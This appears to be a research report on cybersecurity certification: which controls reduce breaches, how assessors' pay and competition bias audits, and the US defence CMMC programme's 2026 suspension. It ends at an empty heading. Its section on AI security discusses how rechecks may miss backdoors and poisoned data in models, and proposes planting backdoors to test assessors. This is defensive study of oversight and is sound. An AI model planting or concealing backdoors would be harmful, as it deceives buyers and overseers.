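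More recent data support the point about implementation. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of Marsh's customers with software to detect attacks on their computers rose from 82% to 91% in two years, and the share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Once nearly every firm says it has a control, how widely firms use it is a better way to tell good firms from bad ones. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that each additional 25% of computers covered by detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.

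The same analysis ranks incident planning fifth among the controls, although it mostly helps after a breach has begun. Marsh thinks planning encourages better security habits, but it could equally be that firms that already had those habits are more likely to plan.

### Measuring security from outside

Questionnaires depend on what firms know and are willing to admit. Researchers can instead look for signs of poor management that anyone can see from the internet. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) used such signs to predict which organisations would suffer a publicly reported incident.

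The researchers looked for five kinds of misconfiguration, including mail servers that forward messages for strangers and websites with security certificates that browsers do not trust. They also recorded the size of each network and how many of its addresses appeared each day on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks. With summary statistics, this came to 258 measurements per organisation. They trained a machine-learning program on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones, using more than 1,000 incident reports in total. At one setting, it flagged 90% of the victims and 10% of the other organisations.

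These rates are less useful when victims are rare. The study's data included fewer than 1,000 victims and nearly three million other networks, so flagging 10% of the others would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 300 flagged networks would be a known victim. The method would be more useful to a buyer with 1,000 suppliers, 50 of which will suffer a breach. At the same accuracy, it would flag 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so a flagged supplier would have a 32% chance of a breach, compared with 0.6% for an unflagged one.

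A buyer would probably get lower accuracy than this. Liu and colleagues compared victims with randomly chosen networks, many of which were presumably small and of little interest to attackers. Competing suppliers resemble each other more. Many incidents go unreported, so some of the "false alarms" may have been real victims. Two of the researchers worked for QuadMetrics, a company that sold security ratings.

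The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its data come from 2013 and 2014. Woods and Seymour excluded research from before 2017 because ransomware and other changes may have made it out of date. But later studies support the general approach. In two studies that matched Marsh's claims with scans by ratings companies, patching speed was the second-best predictor of a claim. Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023) reports a strong relationship between the quality of firms' practices and reported incidents, though Bitsight sells security ratings.

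Much of this predictive power may come from firm size. In one study that Woods and Seymour cite, the number of addresses and websites a hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Outside measurements also miss most of what happens inside a firm, including who can copy a sensitive file and whether anyone reads the logs.

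One clear advantage of the scans over a checklist is that a buyer can repeat them every day without the supplier's help. But the misconfigurations that Liu and colleagues measured are mostly symptoms of careless management, and a supplier that knew about the scan could fix them without managing its systems any more carefully.

### What a longer list adds

If a few controls provide most of the benefit, a higher tier with many more requirements may add little. Suppose firms without working controls have a 10% chance of a breach each year, and a handful of core controls lowers it to 4%. If those controls work at only 70% of certified firms, the average risk is 5.8%. A longer list of requirements that prevented a tenth of the remaining breaches would lower the average to 5.2%. Better checks that raised the share of firms with working core controls to 90% would lower it to 4.6%.

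These numbers are invented, but the studies suggest that the gap between having a control and running it well is large. An assessor could measure this gap by recording what share of machines a control covers, or how many days the firm actually takes to install patches. Most of the insurers' patching figures are for targets, which a firm can set but not meet. Some schemes already test controls in operation. For example, the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2* (2025) tells assessors to check whether a firm's defences stop malware sent by email.

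A scheme could also choose its controls based on evidence and keep the list short. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, did this for Indiana's local governments after deciding that it could not reasonably adopt any existing standard in full.

The case for a short list is weaker against more capable attackers. Nearly all these studies concern ordinary businesses. Against a foreign intelligence service that keeps looking for another way in, the additional controls in a higher tier could matter a great deal. The evidence on such controls is thin, partly because researchers tend to study what they can observe from outside. The Pentagon has asked industry which controls reduce risk the most. For many of the 110 requirements at CMMC Level 2, nobody has yet collected the data needed to answer that question.

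## Experiments and field studies of assessors' incentives

A well-chosen list of controls does little good if assessors pass firms that lack them, and most certification schemes give assessors a reason to do so. The assessed firm chooses and pays the assessor, and can choose a different one next time. It may also buy advice from the same company, which then has more to lose by reporting bad news. There seem to be no good experiments on assessors of AI systems, so the best evidence comes from factories, online shops and garages.

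### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an assessor finds gaps that should fail a client. A lenient report pays if

(increase in the chance of keeping the client) × (future profit from the client) > (chance of being caught) × (loss if caught).

Suppose the assessor makes a profit of $20,000 on each assessment and the client will need three more. A failed client has a 40% chance of staying and a passed one has a 90% chance, so passing the client raises the assessor's expected profit by 50% of $60,000, or $30,000. If the assessor would lose its accreditation, worth $1 million in future profit, for wrongly passing a client and being exposed, then failing a client that should fail is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 3%.

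| Situation | Gain from leniency | Loss if caught | Honesty pays if the chance of being caught is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | 3% |
| The assessor also expects $60,000 profit from selling the client advice | $60,000 | $1,000,000 | 6% |
| The assessor is small and has less business to lose | $30,000 | $300,000 | 10% |
| The buyer assigns the assessor and fixes the fee | $0 | $1,000,000 | 0% |

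Heavier penalties help less than they seem to, because an assessor cannot lose more than its business is worth. Assigning the assessor removes the gain from pleasing the client, but the assessor could still take a bribe or save money by skipping tests. A scheme that assigns assessors therefore still needs a way to catch false reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so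 some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010. At these plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.

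In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next 25% earned 40,000 and the least accurate 25% earned 35,000, so average pay did not change.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that still hired their own auditors. The figures below follow from the published estimates.

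| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to repeat readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Plants under the new rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. For dust from boilers, 73% of ordinary auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings did. An auditor who wants to please a client without attracting attention would report readings just below the limit. The new rules did not end the practice, since 39% of auditors' readings under them still fell in this range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

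In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come mainly from attracting better auditors. Ordinary auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and chose not to report it. The difference within firms is less certain after controlling for the true level of pollution (p = 0.12), because far fewer plants had repeat readings.

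Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of this reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of it, and the estimate drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

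The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and the others little reason to change.

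### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each of the four changes separately, so they tested them as a package. The experiment therefore cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without central payment, or whether either would have worked without repeat checks.

The evidence about the bonus is weaker. When it began, auditors under the new rules reported pollution about 0.26 standard deviations higher than the trend predicted. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus improved accuracy on its own. But auditors also received new assignments at the start of each year, and reported pollution drifted down during both years, so some of the jump could come from auditors being stricter with plants that are new to them.

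The evidence on repeat checks is also tentative. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at plants that hired their own auditors, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Higher pay probably did not work simply by giving audit firms more money, since the firms that worked under both systems did not improve at every plant they audited.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. This reasoning is convincing and suggests that a government should be wary of adopting only the cheapest part.

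The whole package seems to have been affordable in Gujarat. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges that repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

### An online shop with 35 planted flaws

The payment card industry runs a tiered security scheme much closer to CMMC. A shop's level depends on how many card payments it takes a year. Shops at every level must fill in a questionnaire and pass a remote scan each quarter, but only the largest need an on-site audit. The shop picks the scanning company from an approved list and pays it. A scanner can check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest questionnaire.

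In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a working online shop with 35 security flaws and ordered scans of it from six companies, four of them approved under the certification scheme. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the scheme's rules required the shop to fix 26 of those. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the company demanded and ordered another, until the shop passed. They withheld the companies' names because some companies' terms forbid customers from publishing test results.

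| Scanning company | Approved | Price | Missed in first scan, out of 29 | Left when the shop passed | Of those left, found but not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 a year | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B and C (same scanning system) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 12 | 18 | 7 |
| D | Yes | $250 a year | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| E | No | $59 a quarter | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| F | No | $67 a month | 22 | 25 | 4 |

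Every company eventually certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None of the companies noticed that the shop sent passwords and other sensitive information unencrypted, or that an attacker could send commands to its database through the login pages.

The last two columns help distinguish inability from leniency. The companies seem to have tried to find most of the flaws they missed, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Changing who pays them would not make their software better. But B and C found that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database and passed the shop anyway, although the scheme's rules make this an automatic failure. That looks more like leniency, though the study could not establish a motive, and the companies may have programmed their software badly.

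Strict assessment also creates extra work for honest customers. Company A found the most flaws, but it also reported one that did not exist, and the researchers had to change their code to satisfy the company. A shop that wanted a quick certificate would have had good reason to choose one of the other companies.

At least one approved company has described customers doing this. Jeremiah Grossman, then technology chief of WhiteHat Security, told eWEEK's *Security Experts* in 2007 that some customers who needed to pass argued over the severity of flaws, and that his company sent them to a competitor it thought would pass them. This is only one executive's account, and he had an interest in portraying his competitors as lax.

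Rahaman and colleagues then scanned 1,203 real websites that take card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is weaker evidence about the scanning companies, because the researchers assumed, but could not confirm, that most of the sites had passed a scan.

The council that runs the scheme tests scanning companies before approving them. It told the researchers that it keeps changing these tests so that companies cannot learn them, and that it warns or removes companies after feedback from their customers. That feedback is unlikely to expose much leniency, since a shop that passes easily has no reason to complain. Test purchases like the researchers' would be a better check, because the company does not know it is being tested.

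### Competition and side business

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied how competition affects assessors, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, but stations can still attract customers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

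The researchers adjusted for the car's type, age, mileage and area, and found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars fail, so with each extra competitor, a little over 1% of the cars that should fail would pass instead. This effect is small but adds up where many stations are close together.

Bennett and colleagues found that each extra competitor raised the pass rate for cars from before 2001 by about 0.25 points. They didn't measure the cars' true emissions, so cars in busy areas might have been cleaner, but two other findings make this unlikely. Competition had no such effect at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. It also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 or later, for which the rules made one common way of cheating harder.

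New stations reacted to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones. This fits the payoff example, in which a small assessor has less to lose. But new stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones, and by the published estimates they became more lenient than established ones only when they had about five competitors. New stations' leniency therefore seems to come from the need to win customers rather than from carelessness.

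Selling other services probably makes the temptation much stronger. A test brings in only $11 or $27, depending on the area, but most stations also repair cars. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one 2006 Jeep, about half of which is typically gross profit. A station that annoys a driver could lose far more than it earns from the test. A security assessor that also sells advice or software is in a similar position. A rule against selling these to a client it assesses would reduce the pressure, but the client could still take its next assessment elsewhere.

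Competition gives assessors less incentive for leniency when clients have few alternatives. The shortage of CMMC assessors may therefore weaken this incentive for now, but the incentive could grow as more assessment firms enter the market.

### Who pays, and who has been there before

Large brands also hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. According to its video abstract, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

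Nobody repeated these audits to find out how many violations there really were. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, and a supplier may have fixed its problems before the same team returned. The results are therefore less conclusive than those from Gujarat, but they also suggest that who pays for an audit affects what auditors report. They suggest that auditors' skill and familiarity with the supplier matter too.

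For complex work, this creates a trade-off. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a long time, as in financial auditing. An AI developer's training systems would probably take at least as long to understand. One compromise would be to keep the assessment firm for several years but change some of its team at each visit.

### Reputation and liability

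A common reply is that assessors have good reasons to be honest anyway. An assessor known for accuracy can charge more because buyers trust its certificates, and one that files a false report risks lawsuits or losing its accreditation.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, found some support for the first part of this in Gujarat. They measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired in the ordinary way. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th. It also earned more for consulting, and its clients received 22% fewer costly penalties from the regulator. With only 17 firms, these estimates are imprecise, and the difference in audit fees is not statistically significant.

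Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator they had little to hide. This could work because the regulator, according to its head, knew which auditors were good. But reputation supported only a few accurate auditors. Of the 17 audit firms, 15 under-reported pollution on average, and the worst did so by 1.5 standard deviations.

Reputation also works only if buyers can find out which assessors are accurate. In the payment card scheme, contracts that forbid publishing test results make this difficult. A government could help by publishing how often repeat checks contradict each assessor.

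A market with only a few large assessors might give each more reason to protect its reputation. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging example. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite a study that found ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market.

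*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that misconduct need not take hold among many small firms, for example if they respond to new competitors by specialising. The accurate auditors in Gujarat may have survived this way. However, the New York data show what happened in a real market where firms had little else to compete on.

The evidence on penalties is also discouraging. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certification for filing false reports, and many filed them anyway, presumably because the regulator hardly ever checked. The threat of a lawsuit likewise deters an assessor only if someone is likely to discover the false report and connect it to the harm.

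### Applying these findings to AI security

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second person could take the same measurement at the same chimney a couple of weeks later. Parts of an AI security assessment can be repeated in the same way. A second assessor can check whether administrators need multi-factor login, who has permission to copy the weights, and whether the logs record each download. The second visit would have to follow quickly, or a different result might only mean that the developer had changed its systems.

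For these controls, repeat checks like Gujarat's should strongly deter false reports. If a scheme rechecked 20% of assessments and each recheck reliably exposed a false report, the chance of being caught would exceed every threshold in the payoff table. An assessor that filed 15 false reports a year would have about a 96% chance of having at least one rechecked.

Rechecking is less likely to expose false reports about backdoors and poisoned data, because two honest assessors could examine the same model and both miss the problem. Suppose a second assessor would notice only one in ten of the backdoors that the first had ignored. Rechecking 20% of assessments would then expose 2% of false reports, which is below even the lowest threshold for an assessor that depends on its client. Agreement between the two assessors would also be weak evidence that the model was safe.

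A buyer could get around part of this problem by planting the flaw itself, as Rahaman and colleagues did. It could put a backdoor in a model, have a cooperating supplier submit the model for assessment, and see whether the assessor reports the backdoor. The buyer would already know the model's true state, so nobody would need to work it out. But the test shows only whether assessors can find the kinds of backdoor the buyer thought to plant. The buyer would also have to keep changing them, or assessors would learn to look only for those.

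Bonuses for accuracy are harder to transfer. If a scheme paid assessors for accurate findings about login settings, they would have a reason to spend less time on the origins of the training data, which are harder to verify. It may be better to pay bonuses only for checks with a known answer, including planted flaws, and to pay for the rest by the hour, with a required minimum number of hours.

Random assignment and central payment would be easier to apply to AI, since neither requires anyone to establish the correct result of an assessment. A government could assign assessors from a pool and recover the cost through a fee on suppliers. It would need to match assessors to work they understand, because an independent assessor without experience of machine learning could still miss most problems. The Gujarat reform included both random assignment and central payment, but their separate effects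 are unknown.

Better incentives should therefore improve certificates that cover weight theft more than those that cover poisoning, because assessors' honesty is a large part of the problem with weight theft, while even honest assessors may often miss poisoning.

Accurate reports will also change suppliers' behaviour only if buyers act on them. If the Department of Defense refused contracts only to AI suppliers with the worst results, those that fell slightly short of the standard would have as little reason to improve as the moderately dirty plants in Gujarat.

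## The record of the US defence certification programme

Katie Arrington, who led the Department of Defense's work on CMMC from 2019, writes in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Nextgov, 2026) that contractors could previously promise to follow basic practices without anyone checking. She says adversaries noticed this gap long before Washington did. In July 2026, the department suspended the programme's main check on those promises, before outside assessors had examined most contractors.

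### Self-reported and checked scores

In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements for protecting sensitive information. The department started CMMC in response, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and found that all of them violated NIST's standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) by the think tank CSIS. If those 10 were a random sample, the share of such contractors in violation would very probably be above 70%. But missing any one of the standard's 110 requirements counts as a violation, so the result does not show how weak their defences were.

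Contractors also file a score in a government database. The score starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each requirement the contractor misses, so it can fall below zero. In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in a case where an outside assessment had contradicted its reported score. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled a similar case for $875,000. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, notes that liability in these cases comes from the false certification, whether or not a breach happens. The settlements show that the government will pursue misreporting, but they don't show how common it is, because prosecutors learn of a case only if someone reveals it.

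Two surveys published in August 2026 suggest that doubtful scores are common. Both come from companies that sell compliance products or services to defence contractors, and neither company checked the scores. One of them, CyberSheath, commissioned a survey of 302 contractors. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports these results:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
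|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-reported score, out of 110 | Zero or below | 33 | 51 |
| Extremely or very confident that their score is accurate | 94% | 89% | 65% |

Even if the scores are accurate, they are low. A contractor with a score of 51 has missed at least 12 requirements and is 37 points short of the 88 needed for even conditional Level 2 status. Only 1% of the contractors believed they were completely prepared for certification.

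Confidence may have fallen as scores rose because contractors inflated their scores once the department began to require self-assessments in new contracts. Or contractors may have studied the requirements more closely as outside assessments approached, and realised that they had misread some of them. In that case, the prospect of verification was useful even before the assessments took place. A different mix of respondents each year might also explain part of the change. The suspension cannot explain the doubts, because the survey took place before it, in May 2026.

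The other company, Kiteworks, surveyed 273 organisations in the days after the suspension. Its summary, *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026), concludes that "confidence is outrunning evidence". *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the two surveys as consistent. Both surveys indicate that many contractors would struggle to prove what they report, but both vendors profit when contractors worry about being unable to prove it.

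The department could get much better evidence from its own records. GAO describes one government database that stores self-assessments and another that stores outside assessments. Analysts could compare the two scores for every contractor that has both, using self-assessments filed before the contractor began preparing for the outside assessment. No such comparison appears to be public. A comparison would mostly cover firms confident enough to seek an early assessment, so the gap between the two scores would probably be larger among other firms.

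### The case for suspension

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II of the programme, which would have made third-party assessment a regular condition of contracts from 10 November. The announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), cites "prohibitive compliance costs" and says that CMMC is forcing innovative companies out of defence work, but does not say how many have left. Chief information officer Kirsten Davies called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, in a memorandum quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026).

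Davies also pointed to a shortage of assessors, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. More than 100,000 companies needed third-party assessments, and only about 100 assessors had approval to carry them out.

The 100 assessors are firms. GAO counted 92 firms and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025, and there were 103 firms by May 2026, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026). If 100,000 companies each need an assessment every three years, each of the 633 individuals would have to complete about one a week, even if each assessment needed only one person.

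The shortage would have been less severe at first, because the department planned to phase in the requirement until November 2028. But Payam Pourkhomami, the head of an IT company, told Host that only about 1% of the companies that needed Level 2 certification had it.

In March 2026 GAO warned that the department had not assessed or documented the risk of having too few assessors. Officials replied that such factors were outside their control and that they could waive assessments if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying that companies meet the requirements. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks, and four months later it suspended the assessments.

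### What certification costs

Cost estimates differ mainly in what they include. The CSIS figures below are for a small company seeking an initial Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor.

| What the estimate covers | Cost | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor's fee | About $31,000 | Department of Defense |
| The whole assessment, including preparation, documents and staff time | About $102,000 | Department of Defense |
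| Total costs, including work to meet the standard | Up to about $594,000 | Small Business Administration |

The highest estimate, roughly $593,800 per certification, spread widely and appears, for example, in the trade association ACRA's notice *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance*. If the estimates are comparable, about 83% of that sum pays for things other than the assessment, such as new systems, security staff and repairs to weak networks. The department left these costs out of its own estimate because contracts have required the underlying controls since 2017.

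The suspension removes the outside assessment, but contractors must still meet the standard. A contractor that saves much more than $102,000 therefore probably was not meeting its obligations and no longer expects anyone to find out. An important exception is small subcontractors whose work does not currently involve controlled information. CSIS reports that large contractors have increasingly demanded Level 2 from them in case their work involves it later. These subcontractors could save the full amount without breaking any government rule if their customers also drop the demand.

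Davies also cited an estimate that the later phases would cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. At $593,800 each, $7 billion would pay for about 11,800 certifications, roughly a third of the number needed each year if 100,000 companies renewed every three years. The two estimates must therefore rest on different assumptions.

Contractors' answers about cost are mixed. In CyberSheath's survey, 77% said their compliance budgets were about right or more than enough, and 90% favoured a legal minimum standard. However, the survey could not include companies that had left defence work or never entered it because of the cost, which are the companies the department says it is worried about.

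### What stayed in force

Self-assessments and the underlying security requirements still apply, and contractors can still face legal action over them, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) says. The department said it would carry out "select government-led assessments". But contracting officers must remove third-party assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

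They must also remove the government-run Level 3 assessments. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* confirms that the later phases, including the one that would have introduced Level 3, are suspended too. A shortage of private assessors affects Level 3 only indirectly, because a contractor must pass a third-party Level 2 assessment first. The department could have kept both assessments for the much smaller group of contractors that need Level 3. Suspending Level 3 matters for AI because it is the existing tier closest to the protection Congress wants for the most capable systems.

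For most contractors, the main deterrent to misreporting is now the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment. Ramish and Prince, both lawyers, warn that the pause may increase contractors' risk under this law. The threat may still be too weak for some firms. If a contractor could save $492,000, the difference between the two larger estimates above, by falsely reporting a good score, and would pay $4.6 million if caught, as MORSECORP did, reporting honestly is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above about 11%. With a penalty of $875,000, the chance would have to be above 56%. Losing future contracts would lower both thresholds, but a few government spot checks among 100,000 companies are unlikely to bring the chance of being caught close to either.

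### Two views of outside assessment

Davies's main argument against the existing programme is that an assessment covers only one moment. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said at a conference in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She wants continuous checks that keep pace with the threat, especially now that frontier AI models allow faster and larger attacks.

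She is right that a three-year certificate can go out of date quickly, but the Level 2 self-assessment, which the department kept, also happens only every three years. The suspension removed the outside check without making the remaining checks more frequent.

Continuous checks would need a way to collect data from contractors, and parts of one already exist. The National Security Agency offers contractors free scans of the systems they expose to the internet and automated tests that imitate hackers inside their networks. In August 2025, according to GAO, the scans had just over 1,300 participants and the tests just over 500, out of roughly 200,000 companies in the defence industry. If the department required such tests, it would have outside measurements of security, which are harder to inflate than a self-reported score, though a company could still fix only what the tests look for.

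Davies also criticises CMMC for protecting information but not the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. An attacker can do serious harm by sabotaging that machinery, without stealing any information.

Arrington, who also served as the department's acting chief information officer, thinks the standard is right but poorly targeted. She says that officials and contractors decide inconsistently what counts as controlled unclassified information, so two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can face completely different assessments. Some small firms pay for protection they don't need, while others with sensitive data face lighter requirements. She suggests using AI to flag likely errors in contracts and having a government official make the final decision. She also suggests offering small businesses loans for security improvements.

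Although their conclusions differ, the two officials agree in part, as Davies's office has also named inconsistent marking of information as a main complaint from industry. Better marking could also reduce the assessors' workload. If 40% of the 100,000 companies did not need Level 2, assessments would fall from about 33,000 a year to 20,000. Even then, each certified individual would have to complete about 32 a year working alone, and more if assessors work in teams.

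Arrington and Davies disagree about whether to keep outside assessment while these problems are fixed. Arrington's argument for keeping it is stronger, because audits had already found self-attestation unreliable and poor marking does not make it more reliable. But she built the programme she is defending, and neither she nor Davies gives figures on whether assessed contractors suffer fewer intrusions.

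The Cyber AB, the private body that authorises assessor firms, also has an interest in the outcome. In its reply to the department, it defends the market-based model as the opposite of bureaucracy but supports reducing "inconsistent conformity interpretations". This concession matters because inconsistency makes it easier for contractors to shop around for a lenient assessor.

### Questions to industry and the October proposals

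The department asked industry seven questions about reform (reproduced in SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026), including which controls have delivered the most "actual risk reduction" and which cost the most for the "least measurable improvement". These are the right questions for a scheme with 110 requirements, but the department asked them six years after establishing the programme, which suggests that it had no good answers of its own.

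Contractors are a good source on what controls cost, but a poor one on what those controls prevent. A company that has had no breach usually cannot tell which control prevented one, or whether anyone attacked it. Contractors also have a reason to describe expensive controls as useless. Their answers could help the department choose which controls to study, but they are a weak basis for deciding which to drop.

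Davies said the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported pausing the programme and seeking some reform. That figure combines support for a pause with support for reform, though someone could want reform without a pause. Companies that found the programme a burden were probably also more likely to reply.

Some of the responses suggest that assessment fees may not be the main problem. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises reporting by Federal News Network, says that internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protection, and some named the cost of third-party assessment. Many of these expenses would remain even if the department abolished outside assessment.

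By late October the department's task force had outlined several options, according to Hive Systems:

- More consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of information and clearer rules on which systems need protection.
- Credit for work that a contractor has already done under other security frameworks.
- Different deadlines for fixing certain gaps.
- A move to the third revision of NIST's standard.
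- A narrower restart of Phase II.

The department had not approved any of these, and no later decision appears to be public. Phase II was originally due to start in November, but third-party assessments did not become a general requirement then.

Clearer guidance would address the inconsistency that The Cyber AB describes, and a narrower restart would suit the number of assessors available. Giving credit for other frameworks would avoid duplicate work, but the evidence that those frameworks prevent breaches is no better than the evidence for CMMC. The programme also adapts slowly. NIST published the third revision in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the second, which dates from 2020. Officials told GAO that updating assessors' training and exams could take up to a year after the department changes its rules. An AI standard that changed this slowly would fall far behind new methods of attack.

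### Little evidence about breaches

In 2021 GAO recommended that the department develop outcome-oriented performance measures for CMMC, and it now says the department has done so. GAO's 2026 review credited the department with including performance measures in its plans, but assessed only planning documents, not the programme's effect on intrusions. No results from the measures appear to be public. The inspector general's 2019 and 2022 audits examined whether contractors met the requirements, but not whether compliant contractors suffered fewer breaches.

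There is also little public evidence on how accurate the assessors are. The programme sets strict entry requirements for them. A lead assessor, for example, needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. Contractors can appeal an assessor's decision, and The Cyber AB decides disputes that the two cannot settle. Appeals can correct assessors who are too strict, but catching lenient ones would require repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

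The programme has also had little time to affect breaches, since the suspension came eight months into a first phase that relied on self-assessment. If Pourkhomami's estimate is right, about 1,000 contractors had Level 2 certification by May 2026, and many had presumably held it for only a few months.

That is still enough for a useful study. Contractors must already report certain cyber incidents to the department, so analysts could match those reports with certification records. If contractors noticed and reported every breach, comparing 1,000 certified contractors with 99,000 others over a full year would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the breach rate from 6% to 4%. In practice, contractors will miss some breaches. The comparison would also be biased, because firms that volunteer early for certification are probably more careful than others.

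The phased schedule could have reduced this selection problem, because the timing of each contractor's outside assessment would have depended on when its contracts came up. The suspension removed that chance for comparison, but a narrower restart could create a better one. With too few assessors for everyone, the department could use a lottery to decide which eligible contractors go first, then compare intrusions at those contractors with intrusions at contractors still waiting.

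## Case reports of certificates that failed

Companies with well-known security certificates still suffer breaches, and there are three usual explanations. The assessment may have been false, as with MORSECORP's self-reported defence score or the scanning companies that passed an online shop with planted flaws. It may have been accurate, but the controls lapsed afterwards. Or the attack may have come through something the assessor did not have to examine. Each problem needs a different remedy. Assigning assessors at random, for example, could reduce false reports but would not help with a control that stops working a month after the assessor's visit.

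Case reports can show how certificates fail, but not how often. Suppose 40,000 firms hold a certificate that halves their yearly chance of a breach from 6% to 3%. They would still suffer about 1,200 breaches a year, enough for a long list of apparent failures. The certificate would also prevent about 1,200 breaches a year, but no case reports would record them. A list of breached certificate holders also doesn't show whether uncertified firms do worse.

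### The allegations against Delve

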